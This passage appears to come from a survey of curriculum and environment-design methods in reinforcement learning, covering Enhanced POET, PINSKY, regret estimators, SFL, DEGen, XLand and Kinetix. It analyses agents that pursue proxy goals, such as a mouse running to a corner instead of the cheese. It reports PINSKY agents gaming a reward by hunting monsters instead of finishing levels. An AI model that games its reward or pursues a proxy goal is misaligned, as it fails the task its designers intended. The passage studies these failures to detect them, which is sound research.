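A fixed list of obstacle settings eventually runs out of new combinations. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground at that point. The first CPPNs are very simple and tend to produce flat or sloping ground. As mutation adds nodes and connections, they can produce increasingly irregular landscapes.

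Such landscapes have no natural list of settings to compare, so Enhanced POET measures a course's novelty by how the agents rank on it. It runs all current and past agents on the course, treats all very low scores as equal and all very high scores as equal, and converts the scores to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. If three agents score 290, 240 and 90 on flat ground, their ranks are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If they score 60, 110 and 240 on a course with stumps, the ranks are reversed, and the distance between the two courses is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. A third course with scores of 250, 180 and 70 would be at distance 0 from the flat one, however different it looked, because the agents rank in the same order on both.

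This measure can work in any domain where agents receive scores, but it needed about 82% more computation than the hand-designed measure to produce equally varied and difficult courses of the original type. Enhanced POET also made transfer stricter by requiring a newcomer to beat the best of the resident agent's last five scores, both before and after one step of training on the new course. The share of tests that led to a replacement fell from about 50% to 22%, and POET reached the same results with about 80% of the computation.

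The accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS) measures whether a run is still producing anything new. A course counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard when tested against all the agents produced so far in the run, and if some agent eventually solved it. The count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations in the original POET but was still rising at 60,000 in Enhanced POET. Its growth in Enhanced POET slowed somewhat after 30,000 iterations because harder courses took longer to solve.

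Direct training with evolution strategies again failed on every late course tested, as did direct training with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A curriculum that gradually raised the landscape from flat to full height also did much worse than POET on those courses.

One run of Enhanced POET took about 12 days on 750 processor cores, while regret-based training in the cheese maze took 80 minutes on a single graphics processor. An experiment like Abdel Sadek and colleagues', which trained many agents at each of several rarities, would require a very large amount of computation at Enhanced POET's scale.

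POET has had many successors. The survey *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025) describes a version that evolves the robot's body along with the course, and another that uses a language model to propose the mutations. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) lists POET alongside regret-based methods as an early example of environments that adapt to agents.

### Game levels and a distracting reward

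*Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents* (Dharna, Togelius and Soros, 2020) adapted POET to two-dimensional video games in a system called PINSKY. The main game is a simplified version of Zelda in which players have to take a key to a door while monsters chase them. Mutation adds, removes or moves objects on the map.

POET's score limits suit the walker because it earns points continuously. Points in PINSKY's game are rarer, and a random edit can make a level impossible. PINSKY therefore uses a different minimal criterion, keeping a level if a planning program can win it and a player making random moves cannot. The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of moves in a copy of the game before choosing a move. Unlike in POET, the current agent's performance doesn't affect whether a level is kept.

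The game's built-in reward gave one point for picking up the key, one for opening the door and one for each monster killed. Agents learned to hunt monsters instead of finishing the level. One took the key, killed a monster and then kept swinging its sword forever. In a level with three monsters, an agent that only hunts gets 3 points, while one that goes straight for the key and the door gets 2. The maximum score of 5 still required finishing the level, but hunting monsters was easier to learn.

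The experimenters then replaced this reward with one for winning quickly. The share of playable levels that PINSKY solved rose from 64% to 90% in one run and to 83% in another. In a harder version with several doors, it rose from 12.7% to 29%. With so few runs, the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, hundreds of evolved levels had not corrected the agents' preference for monsters, and a person had to notice the problem and rewrite the reward. PINSKY checked that a level could be won, but did not favour levels where hunting monsters would do badly.

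The planner's check did help keep the levels varied. In *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022) removed the check from two runs that used the corrected reward. Most levels then became alike, and the share solved fell back to about what it had been under the original reward. In the runs that kept the check, 39% to 75% of the solved levels had depended on transfer between different kinds of level.

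### Specialists and generalists

Each POET agent trains on one course at a time, and most become specialists. The Enhanced POET paper reports that when the agents from the first 80 solved courses of one run were tested on all 80, none could solve all or most of them. Agents from later, harder courses often failed on earlier ones.

Unlike POET, ACCEL trains a single agent on all the levels it selects. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* reports that, in the same walker simulator, ACCEL found and solved courses about as difficult as POET's with less than 0.5% as many simulation steps. On newly drawn courses that met all three difficulty thresholds, the ACCEL agent succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 1% for PLR. It did poorly on six kinds of course that POET had solved, although nine of ten training runs produced an agent that solved at least one of them at least once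 in 100 attempts. That test was harder for ACCEL because its agents faced a new layout with the same settings each time, while POET's agents had each faced one fixed layout.

POET-style training can produce agents that generalise beyond their own courses. In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) let the agents' networks grow during an Enhanced POET run. With their best transfer rule, only 10% of 60 courses produced by other versions of the algorithm remained unsolved, and agents from late in the run generalised better than early ones. These results come from two runs per method, each taking 50,000 to 200,000 processor hours.

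### Could POET expose a proxy goal?

None of these experiments tested for goal misgeneralization, so the answer is an inference from how the algorithm works.

POET varies the terrain but keeps the goal the same. On every course, the finish is at the right-hand end and the agent is rewarded for moving right. "Go right" and "reach the finish" therefore require the same behaviour, however the stumps and gaps are arranged. CPPNs make the landscapes much more varied, but none of them distinguishes between these two goals, much like CoinRun levels with a fixed coin. The original POET work left courses with their own reward functions to future research.

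Suppose mutation could also move a flag that marks the goal. The agent gains reward for getting closer to the flag and loses the same amount for moving away, with the full length of the course worth 300 points. An agent that has only seen flags at the far right runs to the end wherever the flag is. If the flag is a fraction *f* of the way along, the agent earns 300*f* on the way there and then loses 300(1 − *f*), for a total of 600*f* − 300. It scores 150 when the flag is three-quarters of the way along, so POET keeps that course, but 0 when the flag is at the halfway point, so POET discards it. The minimal criterion removes every course with *f* below about 0.58, including those where the agent's proxy goal of running right does the most harm.

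The problem is worse if the reward is all or nothing. If stopping at the flag earns 300 and anything else earns 0, the agent scores 0 on every course where its proxy fails, and POET discards those courses. A designer with an accurate measure of regret would rank them highest. POET also applies the score limits to a copy of the parent's agent before trying any others, so it would discard the course even if another agent in the population did look for the flag.

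With the gradual reward, the mild cases that survive might be enough, just as spreading coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agent. However, that agent trained on many levels, while a POET agent trains on one fixed layout. If the flag is always three-quarters of the way along, "go to the flag" and "stop three-quarters of the way along" produce the same behaviour. An agent that has learned the second rule would score 75 on a child course with the flag at the halfway point, so POET would keep that course and train a copy of the agent to stop there instead. The result could be a collection of agents that had each memorised a stopping place and ignored the flag.

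Transfer would not reliably correct this. POET replaces a course's agent only with one that scores higher on that course, and an agent that always goes to the flag would score no higher than a specialist on the specialist's own course.

A population could still help with detection. If some agents follow the flag and others run to the end, moving the flag changes their ranking, which Enhanced POET would register as novelty. If all the agents share the proxy, this signal disappears. Even when the ranking changes, a person could not tell from a low score alone whether an agent has the wrong goal or cannot get over the obstacles, and would have to watch what it does.

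Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), two of whom helped develop POET, argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that open-ended search may be harder to make safe because its designers set the conditions for discovery and influence the resulting agents only indirectly. They also warn that agents may pursue proxies for whatever the search rewards. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that rules that work early in such a search may stop working later. In POET, the limits of 50, 200 and 300 control which courses survive and reproduce, regardless of how an agent earned its score. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest testing POET's agents in a simulator with altered physical constants. That would show whether the agents' skills carry over, but testing for proxy goals would also require moving the goal.

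PINSKY's criterion looks more suitable for such a test because it would keep a level on which the current agent fails completely, provided that the planner can win. Combined with edits that move the goal and a single agent that trains on many levels, it would avoid the main problems described here. However, tree search needs a fast copy of the environment in which to try out moves, and Dharna and colleagues point out that most interesting environments do not have one.

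## Why regret estimates fail in larger environments

Without a planner like PINSKY's or a shortest-path algorithm, a designer has to estimate regret from the agent's own attempts. In experiments with a simulated robot and with mazes that have a locked door, the usual estimates often picked the wrong levels. They can also miss the levels where an agent consistently pursues a proxy goal.

### Two estimates based on the agent's own attempts

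Most replay methods use one of two scores. Both rely on the agent's value network, which predicts the future return *V*(*o*_*t*) from the agent's observation at step *t*.

Positive value loss (PVL) starts from the surprise at each step, meaning the reward plus the discounted new prediction, minus the old prediction:

δ_*t* = *r*_*t* + γ*V*(*o*_(*t*+1)) − *V*(*o*_*t*)

PVL = (1/*T*) · Σ_*t* max(0, Σ_(*k*≥*t*) (γλ)^(*k*−*t*) · δ_*k*)

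The inner sum adds up the surprises from step *t* to the end of an attempt of length *T*, and λ, a setting between 0 and 1, gives later ones less weight. The maximum then replaces every negative total with 0. If the network predicts a return of 0.3 in a maze and the mouse gets 0.99, the surprises are positive and PVL is high. If the network predicts 0.99 and the mouse misses reachable cheese, the surprises are negative and PVL is close to 0, although the regret is large. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that a score which favours better-than-expected results seems mismatched with regret, even though it has often worked in practice.

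Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) uses the highest return the agent has ever earned on the level, *R*max:

MaxMC = (1/*T*) · Σ_*t* (*R*max − *V*(*o*_*t*))

MaxMC can misestimate regret because *R*max is too low when the agent has never had a good attempt, or because *V* is inaccurate. For example, if a mouse reaches the cheese every time for a return of 0.99, but the network predicts only 0.6 on average, the level scores 0.39 when its true regret is 0. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), MaxMC removes some of the bias in PVL, but misestimated regret remains a fundamental challenge.

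### What the scores selected in JaxNav

Rutherford and colleagues built JaxNav, a simulated navigation task that is closer to real robotics than a gridworld. A robot half a metre wide must drive to a goal on an 11-by-11-metre map, where obstacles can fill up to 60% of the space. Ten times a second, it chooses a forward speed and a turning speed. It observes its speed, the direction of the goal and laser-measured distances to obstacles within 6 metres, so it never sees the whole map. The robot gains 4 points for reaching the goal and loses 4 for a collision, with small adjustments for progress, time and closeness to obstacles. In a version where four robots share a map, existing regret-based methods failed to beat domain randomization.

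To find out why, Rutherford and colleagues ran the best agent trained with PLR and MaxMC on random single-robot levels. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate, and ran the agent on them again. They then compared each level's score with the agent's success rate *p* and with the level's learnability, *p*(1 − *p*). In this formula, *p* is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − *p* is the room for improvement. Learnability peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and is 0 when it always or never succeeds.

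MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered ranked alongside levels it was still learning. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network causes the problem, because a robot that sees only its surroundings can hardly tell how promising its position is.

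They also measured the levels each method had stored and averaged the results over training. The last two rows describe their own method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL).

| Levels | Mean success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, scored with PVL | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR buffer, scored with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL buffer, scored with PVL | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL buffer, scored with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
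| All random levels that SFL tried | 69% | 0.01 |
| Levels that SFL selected | 59% | 0.22 |

Levels in the PLR and ACCEL buffers were hardly more learnable than randomly drawn ones, and the agent could already solve most of them. A mouse that runs to the corner solves the levels with the cheese there. A score that tracks success would fill the buffer with these ordinary levels and crowd out the ones that distinguish running to the corner from seeking the cheese.

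A similar score worked better in the cheese maze. This may be because the max-latest estimator that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used subtracts the agent's measured average return instead of a network's prediction, and because their mice saw the whole grid.

### Sampling for Learnability

SFL drops regret altogether and measures learnability directly:

1. It generates a large batch of random levels.
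2. The current agent attempts each level several times without learning from it, which gives an estimate of *p*.
3. SFL keeps the levels with the highest *p*(1 − *p*).
4. The agent trains for a while on levels drawn from this set, in some tasks mixed with new random ones. Then the process starts again.

In single-robot JaxNav, SFL tried 5,000 levels every 50 training updates and kept 100. Trying them added little time, because the simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel on a graphics processor and the agent does not learn during these trials. A training run took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 minutes for PLR and 84 for the version of PLR that trains only on replayed levels.

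Since average success can hide rare failures, Rutherford and colleagues also designed a worst-case test. They drew 10,000 random levels known to be solvable, ran each trained agent ten times on each level, and selected the small percentage on which that agent did worst. Some levels end up in this group through bad luck, so they reran the agent on those levels and reported the new success rate.

The methods performed about equally well in single-robot JaxNav when averaged over all levels. But agents trained with SFL succeeded more often on their worst levels than agents trained with PLR, ACCEL or domain randomization did on theirs. SFL also beat these methods in the four-robot version and on the worst levels of an ordinary gridworld maze. Replacing MaxMC with learnability improved PLR and ACCEL, which suggests that the MaxMC score was their main weakness.

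In single-robot JaxNav, the only alternative that matched SFL was the failure-rate score 1 − *p*, which is close to true regret but works only on solvable levels. Training on high-regret levels therefore worked in JaxNav, but the practical methods had no way to recognise which levels were solvable.

The worst-case test can miss proxy goals because its levels come from the ordinary random generator. If 1 level in 100,000 is distinguishing, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one.

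Learnability is not the best score everywhere. In a benchmark with simulated four-legged robots, *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) reports that SFL, ACCEL and PAIRED performed similarly and PLR did worse. Giving ACCEL the learnability score from SFL did not improve it there. SFL also needs a deterministic environment and tasks with a clear success or failure. For other tasks, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the agent's rewards on a level.

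### Mazes in which the key is rarely needed

SFL and PLR both depend on a random generator to supply useful levels. Mead and colleagues tested what happens when those levels are rare. They added a key and a locked door to a gridworld maze in which the agent sees only a 5-by-5 patch in front of it. In most random mazes, the agent can ignore the key and walk to the goal, but in a few, the door blocks the way and the agent has to fetch the key first. An agent that has learned to ignore keys resembles the corner-running mouse in that only a rare kind of level reveals the problem, although this agent lacks a skill, whereas the mouse has the wrong goal.

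The experimenters trained agents on 13-by-13 mazes and tested them on eight hand-designed mazes that required the key. Agents trained with domain randomization had a success rate of 52%. PLR did worse, reaching 29% with MaxMC and 3% with PVL. ACCEL reached 72% with MaxMC and 45% with PVL, and SFL reached 68%.

PAIRED performed extremely poorly, probably because its two agents train on the same mazes. If neither has learned to use the key, both fail any maze that requires it, so the difference in their returns, which PAIRED uses to estimate regret, is zero.

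### Maximised Negative Advantage

Mead and colleagues propose an estimate that gives credit for coming close to success. For an attempt that passes through states *s*_0, *s*_1 and so on, define

*F*_*k*(*t*) = *r*_*t* + γ*r*_(*t*+1) + … + γ^(*k*−1)*r*_(*t*+*k*−1) + γ^*k* · *V*(*s*_(*t*+*k*)).

This is what the agent collected in *k* steps, plus the value network's prediction for the state it reached. If the environment has no randomness and the predictions are correct, an agent could repeat those *k* moves and then carry on as usual. The best achievable return from step *t* is therefore at least as large as every *F*_*k*(*t*). Over a stretch of *n* steps, the estimated regret is

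*G*_*n*(*t*) = max(*F*_0(*t*), …, *F*_*n*(*t*)) − *F*_*n*(*t*).

Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA) averages this quantity over different values of *n* and over all steps of the attempt.

Suppose the network predicts a return of 0.4 at the start of a maze and 0.9 when the agent arrives at the door with the key. The agent then leaves without unlocking the door, and the prediction falls to 0.1. Ignoring discounting, the estimated regret over this stretch is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. PVL would mostly reflect the rise rather than the fall, while MaxMC would depend on whether the agent had ever finished the maze.

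With MNA as the score, success on the test mazes rose to 84% for PLR and 90% for ACCEL. However, a value network can be too optimistic, so an unsolvable maze could score highly. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved, and call such levels "approximately unsolvable".

MNA was not better in every task. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into storage places, most random levels are impossible, and many of the rest are hard. ACCEL solved 51% of test puzzles with MaxMC but 21% with MNA, and PLR solved 36% with either. SFL solved 2% and domain randomization none. The researchers suggest that MaxMC may suit tasks where a large share of solvable random levels are difficult.

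### Building the maze as the agent explores

Late feedback hampers designers like the one in PAIRED, so Mead and colleagues also introduced dynamic environment generation (DEGen), which builds the maze during the agent's attempt. Whenever new squares come into the agent's view, the designer fills them with walls, empty space, the goal, the key or the door. It then receives the part of the MNA score that the agent's steps produce before the next placement. The designer therefore gets feedback sooner and never has to learn from squares the agent did not see.

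In the 13-by-13 key mazes, agents trained with DEGen succeeded in 93% of test attempts, compared with 8% for a learned designer that built each maze in advance and also used MNA. The experimenters then enlarged the training mazes but kept the same test mazes:

| Method, all using MNA | 13×13 | 17×17 | 21×21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR | 84% | 77% | 43% |
| ACCEL | 90% | 57% | 31% |
| DEGen | 93% | 78% | 80% |

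Random layouts are less likely to need the key in larger mazes, so the replay methods did worse as the mazes grew. PLR kept up with DEGen at 17×17 but fell far behind at 21×21. Agents in the two larger sizes also trained for half as many updates as those in the smallest, so maze size may not explain the whole drop from the smallest maze to the larger ones.

DEGen takes about four times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL. The table compares methods after equal numbers of agent updates, so the replay methods could have trained for much longer in the same time. DEGen also needs an agent with a limited view and a simple link between parts of the level and what the agent observes. If a mouse could see the whole grid from the start, the designer would have to build the whole level at once, and DEGen would lose most of its advantage. Mead and colleagues expect the link between level and observation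 to be harder to establish in three-dimensional games and real-world robotics.

### Learning that stalls when regret cannot fall

Better regret estimates would expose the problem of unavoidable regret, which Beukman and colleagues tested with T-mazes. In a T-maze, the agent has to guess whether the goal is to the left or the right. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so guessing has an average regret of 1. In the ordinary mazes of the same level space, regret cannot exceed 0.9.

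In the experiment, PLR with exact regret trained almost entirely on T-mazes, and its agents did poorly on ordinary test mazes. The same thing happened in a game with 64 levers, only one of which was correct. Some levels showed the agent the correct lever, while others hid it and multiplied the reward by 10. PLR trained almost entirely on the levels that hid it, and its agents failed even when they could see the correct lever.

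Beukman and colleagues propose a remedy called Refining Minimax Regret Distributions (ReMiDi). It trains the agent on the highest-regret levels for a fixed period, then fills a new buffer with levels the agent can tell apart from the earlier ones. From then on, it updates the agent only on situations that differ from those earlier levels. In the lever game, ReMiDi agents always pulled the correct lever when they could see it. In a robotics test that mixed walking with levels demanding a specific hidden action, a simulated ant scored 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with PLR. The method requires knowing which sequences of observations could have come from the earlier levels. Beukman and colleagues could calculate this in their test environments, but it may be impractical elsewhere.

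Such levels can also allow a proxy goal to persist. If the level space contained both T-mazes and cheese mazes, a mouse that ran to the corner in the cheese mazes and guessed in the T-mazes would still count as a minimax regret agent. Learnability would not help with T-mazes either, because an agent that guesses succeeds half the time, so every T-maze keeps the maximum score of 0.25.

Beukman and colleagues designed their tests to contain unavoidable regret. They say it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because inaccurate estimates hide it, but they expect it to matter more as estimates improve and tasks become more complex.

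### Four mazes for a corner-running mouse

The following example is a constructed illustration, not an experimental result. A mouse always runs to the top-left corner, and the discount is 0.999 per step, as before. The mouse attempts four mazes many times:

- **Cheese in the corner:** the cheese is 12 steps away, and the mouse always reaches it.
- **Cheese elsewhere:** the cheese is 8 steps away in the opposite direction, and the mouse never reaches it.
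- **Cheese on the way:** two equally short routes lead to the corner. The cheese lies 8 steps along one of them, and the mouse takes each route half the time.
- **Cheese walled off:** no route leads to the cheese.

The last column gives the best return the mouse has earned in the maze minus its average return, as in max-latest.

| Maze | Success rate | True regret | Learnability | Best-observed-return regret |
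|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 0 | 0.993 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese on the way | 0.5 | 0.497 | 0.25 | 0.497 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both practical scores are zero for the maze where the proxy does the most harm and for the impossible maze. The mouse has failed every time in both, so its record can't be used to distinguish them. Either score is less likely to reveal a proxy when the agent follows it more consistently.

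Both scores do pick out the maze with the cheese on the way to the corner. Training there should teach the mouse to take the route with the cheese, but it could learn this and still prefer the corner. It is uncertain whether the mouse would also go to cheese in other places.

Scores that use a value network can behave differently for a while. Suppose the network predicts a return of about 0.99 in every maze because the mouse has nearly always found the cheese in the corner. When the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse gets nothing, the prediction error is large, so PLR's original score, the average size of the errors, would flag the maze. PVL would be close to 0 because it drops negative errors, and MaxMC would be negative because *R*max is 0. MNA could start out high because it responds to falling predictions, but the rule for never-solved levels would then set it to zero. Even the original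 PLR score might not distinguish this maze from the walled-off one, which could produce the same error, and the error would fade in both mazes as the network learned to predict a return of 0.

Some evidence suggests that selecting levels by learnability can overlook those an agent fails early. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026) examined a system for Craftax, a survival game used as a benchmark, that chose which tasks to build on partly by using *p*(1 − *p*). Tasks that the agent passed when it first trained on them became eligible to serve as templates for new tasks 58% of the time, compared with only 7.5% for tasks it failed at first. This result concerns difficulty rather than proxy goals, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet studied learnability in connection with proxy goals.

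### How far exploration noise helps

Real agents are less consistent than this mouse because, during training, they choose each move at random with probabilities set by the policy. A mouse heading for the corner therefore sometimes strays onto the cheese.

Suppose this happens in 1% of attempts when the cheese is elsewhere. A single success raises the best-observed-return estimate close to the true regret, as with max-latest earlier, and the estimate stays there as long as the designer keeps the level. Learnability rises only to 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a maze solved half the time. If SFL gave the maze 15 attempts, at least one would succeed about 14% of the time. With exactly one success, SFL's estimate would be 0.06, which may still be too low for the maze to be selected.

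Rutherford and colleagues tested a variant of learnability that approximates true regret, giving high scores to levels the agent seldom solves and zero to those it never solves. It performed about as well as standard learnability in JaxNav but poorly in XLand-Minigrid, a gridworld whose rules and goals change from task to task. A lucky success would change a level's score much more under this variant than under standard learnability.

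The mouse has to get its lucky success before the designer discards the level. If it had a 1% chance of success per attempt and got one attempt at each of the roughly 16 distinguishing levels in the sparsest cheese maze runs, it would have about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once. The odds are better early in training, when the mouse still wanders and has not settled on the corner. A designer that stores the best returns can use those early successes later, but SFL measures success afresh each time and keeps no record of them.

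Accidental successes are likely to help less in richer environments. If success takes two independent accidents in the same attempt, each with a 1% chance, the probability of success is 1 in 10,000. Keys and Chests had already shown how the rarity of lucky high returns can mislead a search. Agents also tend to become less random as they learn. Some training methods counter this with an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping choices unpredictable, but the JaxNav agents trained without one. More randomness would produce more accidental successes, but it would also make a robot more likely to hit a wall.

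### Signals that do not depend on success

Another option is to add a signal that can be high even when the agent never succeeds. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) adds to PVL the error of a network that predicts the agent's next observation. It also favours levels that seem to make other levels easier. Its agents solved 66% of test mazes after 10,000 updates, while ACCEL's solved 54% after 10,000 and 60% after 20,000. On 51-by-51 mazes, the success rates were 27% for TRACED and 20% for ACCEL with twice the training, a difference within the margin of error. In four-robot JaxNav, TRACED performed about as well as SFL.

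Cheese in an unfamiliar place might make the next observation harder to predict, so TRACED could give a distinguishing maze a high score before the mouse has ever solved it. But it would probably give the same score to a maze with the cheese in the same place but walled off. *PACE* (2026) proposes judging a level by how much training on it changes the agent's parameters. That seems less promising here, because a mouse that expects no reward and gets none has little to learn from.

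Telling the two mazes apart requires some knowledge of what is possible in each. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate policy to estimate the highest achievable return. PAIRED's failure in the key mazes shows that this policy would have to be trained differently from the agent, or it could fail in the same mazes. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains a classifier to identify feasible versions of a task. In the maze, the classifier would have to label a level solvable even though the mouse has never solved it. If it were trained only on mazes with the cheese in the corner, it could make the same mistake as the mouse and learn to check for a route to the corner rather than to the cheese.

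## XLand and Kinetix: very large spaces of simulated physical tasks

Whichever score designers use, they can choose only among levels that the generator has produced and the agent has tried. In XLand, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used a great deal of computing power to make the number of these levels very large. Kinetix also makes many levels available, using a physics engine fast enough to run thousands of different ones at once on a single graphics processor.

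### XLand: worlds generated together with their goals

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a space of 3D tasks that each combine a world, a game and the policies of the other players. A world is a landscape of floors and ramps with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. A game gives each player a goal, which combines yes-or-no statements such as "the purple sphere is near the yellow pyramid" or "my opponent cannot see me". The agent receives its goal and a first-person view of the world. A task lasts 900 time steps, and the agent earns one point for each step on which its goal holds.

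XLand worlds of 9 by 9 tiles allow more than 10^16 different landscapes. With about 200 basic statements and up to three alternative ways to satisfy each goal, there are more than 10^37 two-player games.

Most random tasks would be too easy or too hard to learn from. Before training on a task, the system therefore runs the agent and a control policy that moves at random, ten times each. It accepts the task only if

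- the agent rarely gets a high score,
- the agent usually beats the control policy by some margin, and
- the control policy does badly.

The thresholds change during training. Several agents train in parallel, each with its own thresholds. When one agent falls behind another on every measure, it gets a copy of the better agent's network and a slightly altered copy of that agent's thresholds. When Stooke and colleagues removed the filter, the agents' score at the 10th percentile of test tasks fell by about 65%.

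Like POET's minimal criterion, XLand's requirement that the agent beat the control policy discards any task on which an agent pursuing a proxy goal scores nothing. But because XLand's goals change, some proxies earn little reward from the start. An XLand agent that ignores its stated goal fails on most tasks, whereas a CoinRun agent can do well by always running right.

The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks. The researchers examined the other 5% and found that they were impossible. Most required the agent to make its opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one, a rare physics bug had put an object the agent needed out of reach. The generator's check that the landscape was connected did not detect these problems.

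### The adaptive agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) added rules that change what objects do. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and a purple cube appear. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several trials at each task and remembers the earlier ones. The expanded space contains at least 10^40 tasks, from which the team drew a pool of 25 billion in advance.

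The team compared three ways of choosing tasks from the pool: uniform sampling, a filter like the earlier one but with a control policy that does nothing, and PLR, which stored the 1,000 tasks with the largest prediction errors. PLR counted only errors from the last trial, because errors in earlier trials may come from the agent trying things out. Both the filter and PLR did much better than uniform sampling, and PLR did best, especially when the agent had many trials. Each result comes from a single training run, although the team reports little variation between runs.

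People could solve a test task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but the agent could not. The team notes that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. A distinguishing level could be just as rare, even in a space of 10^40 tasks, and searching for one would take a lot of compute, since the main single-agent run took about five weeks on 64 of Google's AI chips.

### What JAX changed

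Reinforcement learning systems have traditionally simulated the environment on ordinary processors and run the agent's network on a graphics processor, with data passing between the two at every step. JAX, a Python library, lets programmers write simulators that run on the graphics processor too, so the whole training loop stays on one chip.

Several tools for environment design use JAX. JaxUED is a library of fast reference implementations of methods such as PLR and ACCEL. DeepMind has not released the code for XLand, but XLand-MiniGrid is an open-source gridworld version of it. Craftax is a procedurally generated survival game in which the agent gathers resources, makes equipment and fights creatures.

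A graphics processor is fast because it applies the same instructions to many sets of numbers at once. This suits grids, but a walking robot and a pinball table have different parts and would normally need different calculations. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) solved this with Jax2D, a two-dimensional physics engine that performs the same calculation for every level. At each step, it calculates a possible collision for every pair of shapes, although most pairs never touch. The extra work is worthwhile because thousands of different levels can run side by side.

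During training, Jax2D reached 824,000 steps per second, compared with 24,000 for Box2D, an established engine that runs on ordinary processors. When the engines were timed on their own, Box2D was faster with fewer than 1,024 parallel environments. JAX therefore helps most when many environments run at once, as in a level search, where the designer tries many candidates.

### Kinetix: four kinds of part and one rule

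Kinetix is the space of tasks built on Jax2D. Every level consists of circles, convex polygons, joints and thrusters. Joints connect shapes and may contain motors. The agent can run each motor forwards or backwards or leave it off, and can switch each thruster on or off. It observes the full state, including the position and speed of every part.

One rule applies everywhere. If the green shape touches the blue shape, the agent gets 1 point and the episode ends. If green touches a red shape, the agent loses 1 point and the episode also ends. Depending on the parts, the same rule can describe a walking robot, a lunar lander or a catapult. Because successes are rare at first, Matthews and colleagues add a small bonus at each step,

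κ · (*d*_*t* − *d*_(*t*+1)),

where *d*_*t* is the distance between green and blue and κ is a constant that keeps the bonus small. Getting closer earns a little, and moving apart costs the same amount.

The random generator starts with an empty box and adds parts one by one, avoiding overlapping shapes. Each level has exactly one green shape, exactly one blue shape and at least one motor or thruster. The generator then runs the level with every motor and thruster off and rejects it if the green shape reaches the blue one anyway. It cannot remove impossible levels this way. Matthews and colleagues consider it largely intractable to determine whether a level can be solved.

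For testing, they built 74 levels by hand. The agents never trained on these, although the generator could in principle have produced them.

### Results by level size

Each agent trained for 5 billion steps on random levels of one size. The main curriculum was SFL, which tried 12,288 random levels at a time and kept the 1,024 with the highest learnability. Half of the training used these levels and the rest used new random ones. The polygon counts below exclude the four that form the floor, walls and ceiling.

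| Size | Polygons | Circles | Joints | Thrusters | SFL agent on handmade levels of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Solved most of them |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Solved a smaller share |
| Large | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 | Improved slowly and unevenly |

SFL beat domain randomization at every level size, but both did worse as levels got larger. On Large levels, the agent trained with domain randomization performed worse than one that acted at random.

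PLR and ACCEL did not significantly outperform domain randomization on Medium or Large levels. Both used the MaxMC estimate of regret, which had also failed to identify learnable levels in the JaxNav robot task. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using MaxMC in complex tasks than against using regret itself. PLR succeeded in XLand with a score based on prediction errors, which also suggests that the choice of score matters, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

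Leaving out the do-nothing filter made no large difference to SFL on Medium levels. This is unsurprising because SFL would already skip levels that are solved by doing nothing.

### When the agent stops learning from good levels

*Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that the choice of levels is only part of the problem. The researchers trained agents in Kinetix for 2 billion steps. PLR earned a higher return than domain randomization, although return is a different measure from the share of handmade levels solved. On Large levels, however, PLR kept giving high priority to levels with low learnability.

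The networks also deteriorated. Their weights kept growing, and on Large levels the value network became much worse at ranking situations by the return that followed. Most practical regret estimates depend on that network, so its decline probably also worsened the choice of levels.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues then changed the learner but kept the curriculum rules the same. They limited the size of the weights and trained the value network to predict a spread of possible returns instead of a single number. Aggregate performance across PLR, SFL and ACCEL improved at all three sizes. An experiment on proxy goals would need a similar precaution. If an agent keeps failing on distinguishing levels already in the buffer, the search may have worked, but the network may have lost its ability to learn from the levels it found.

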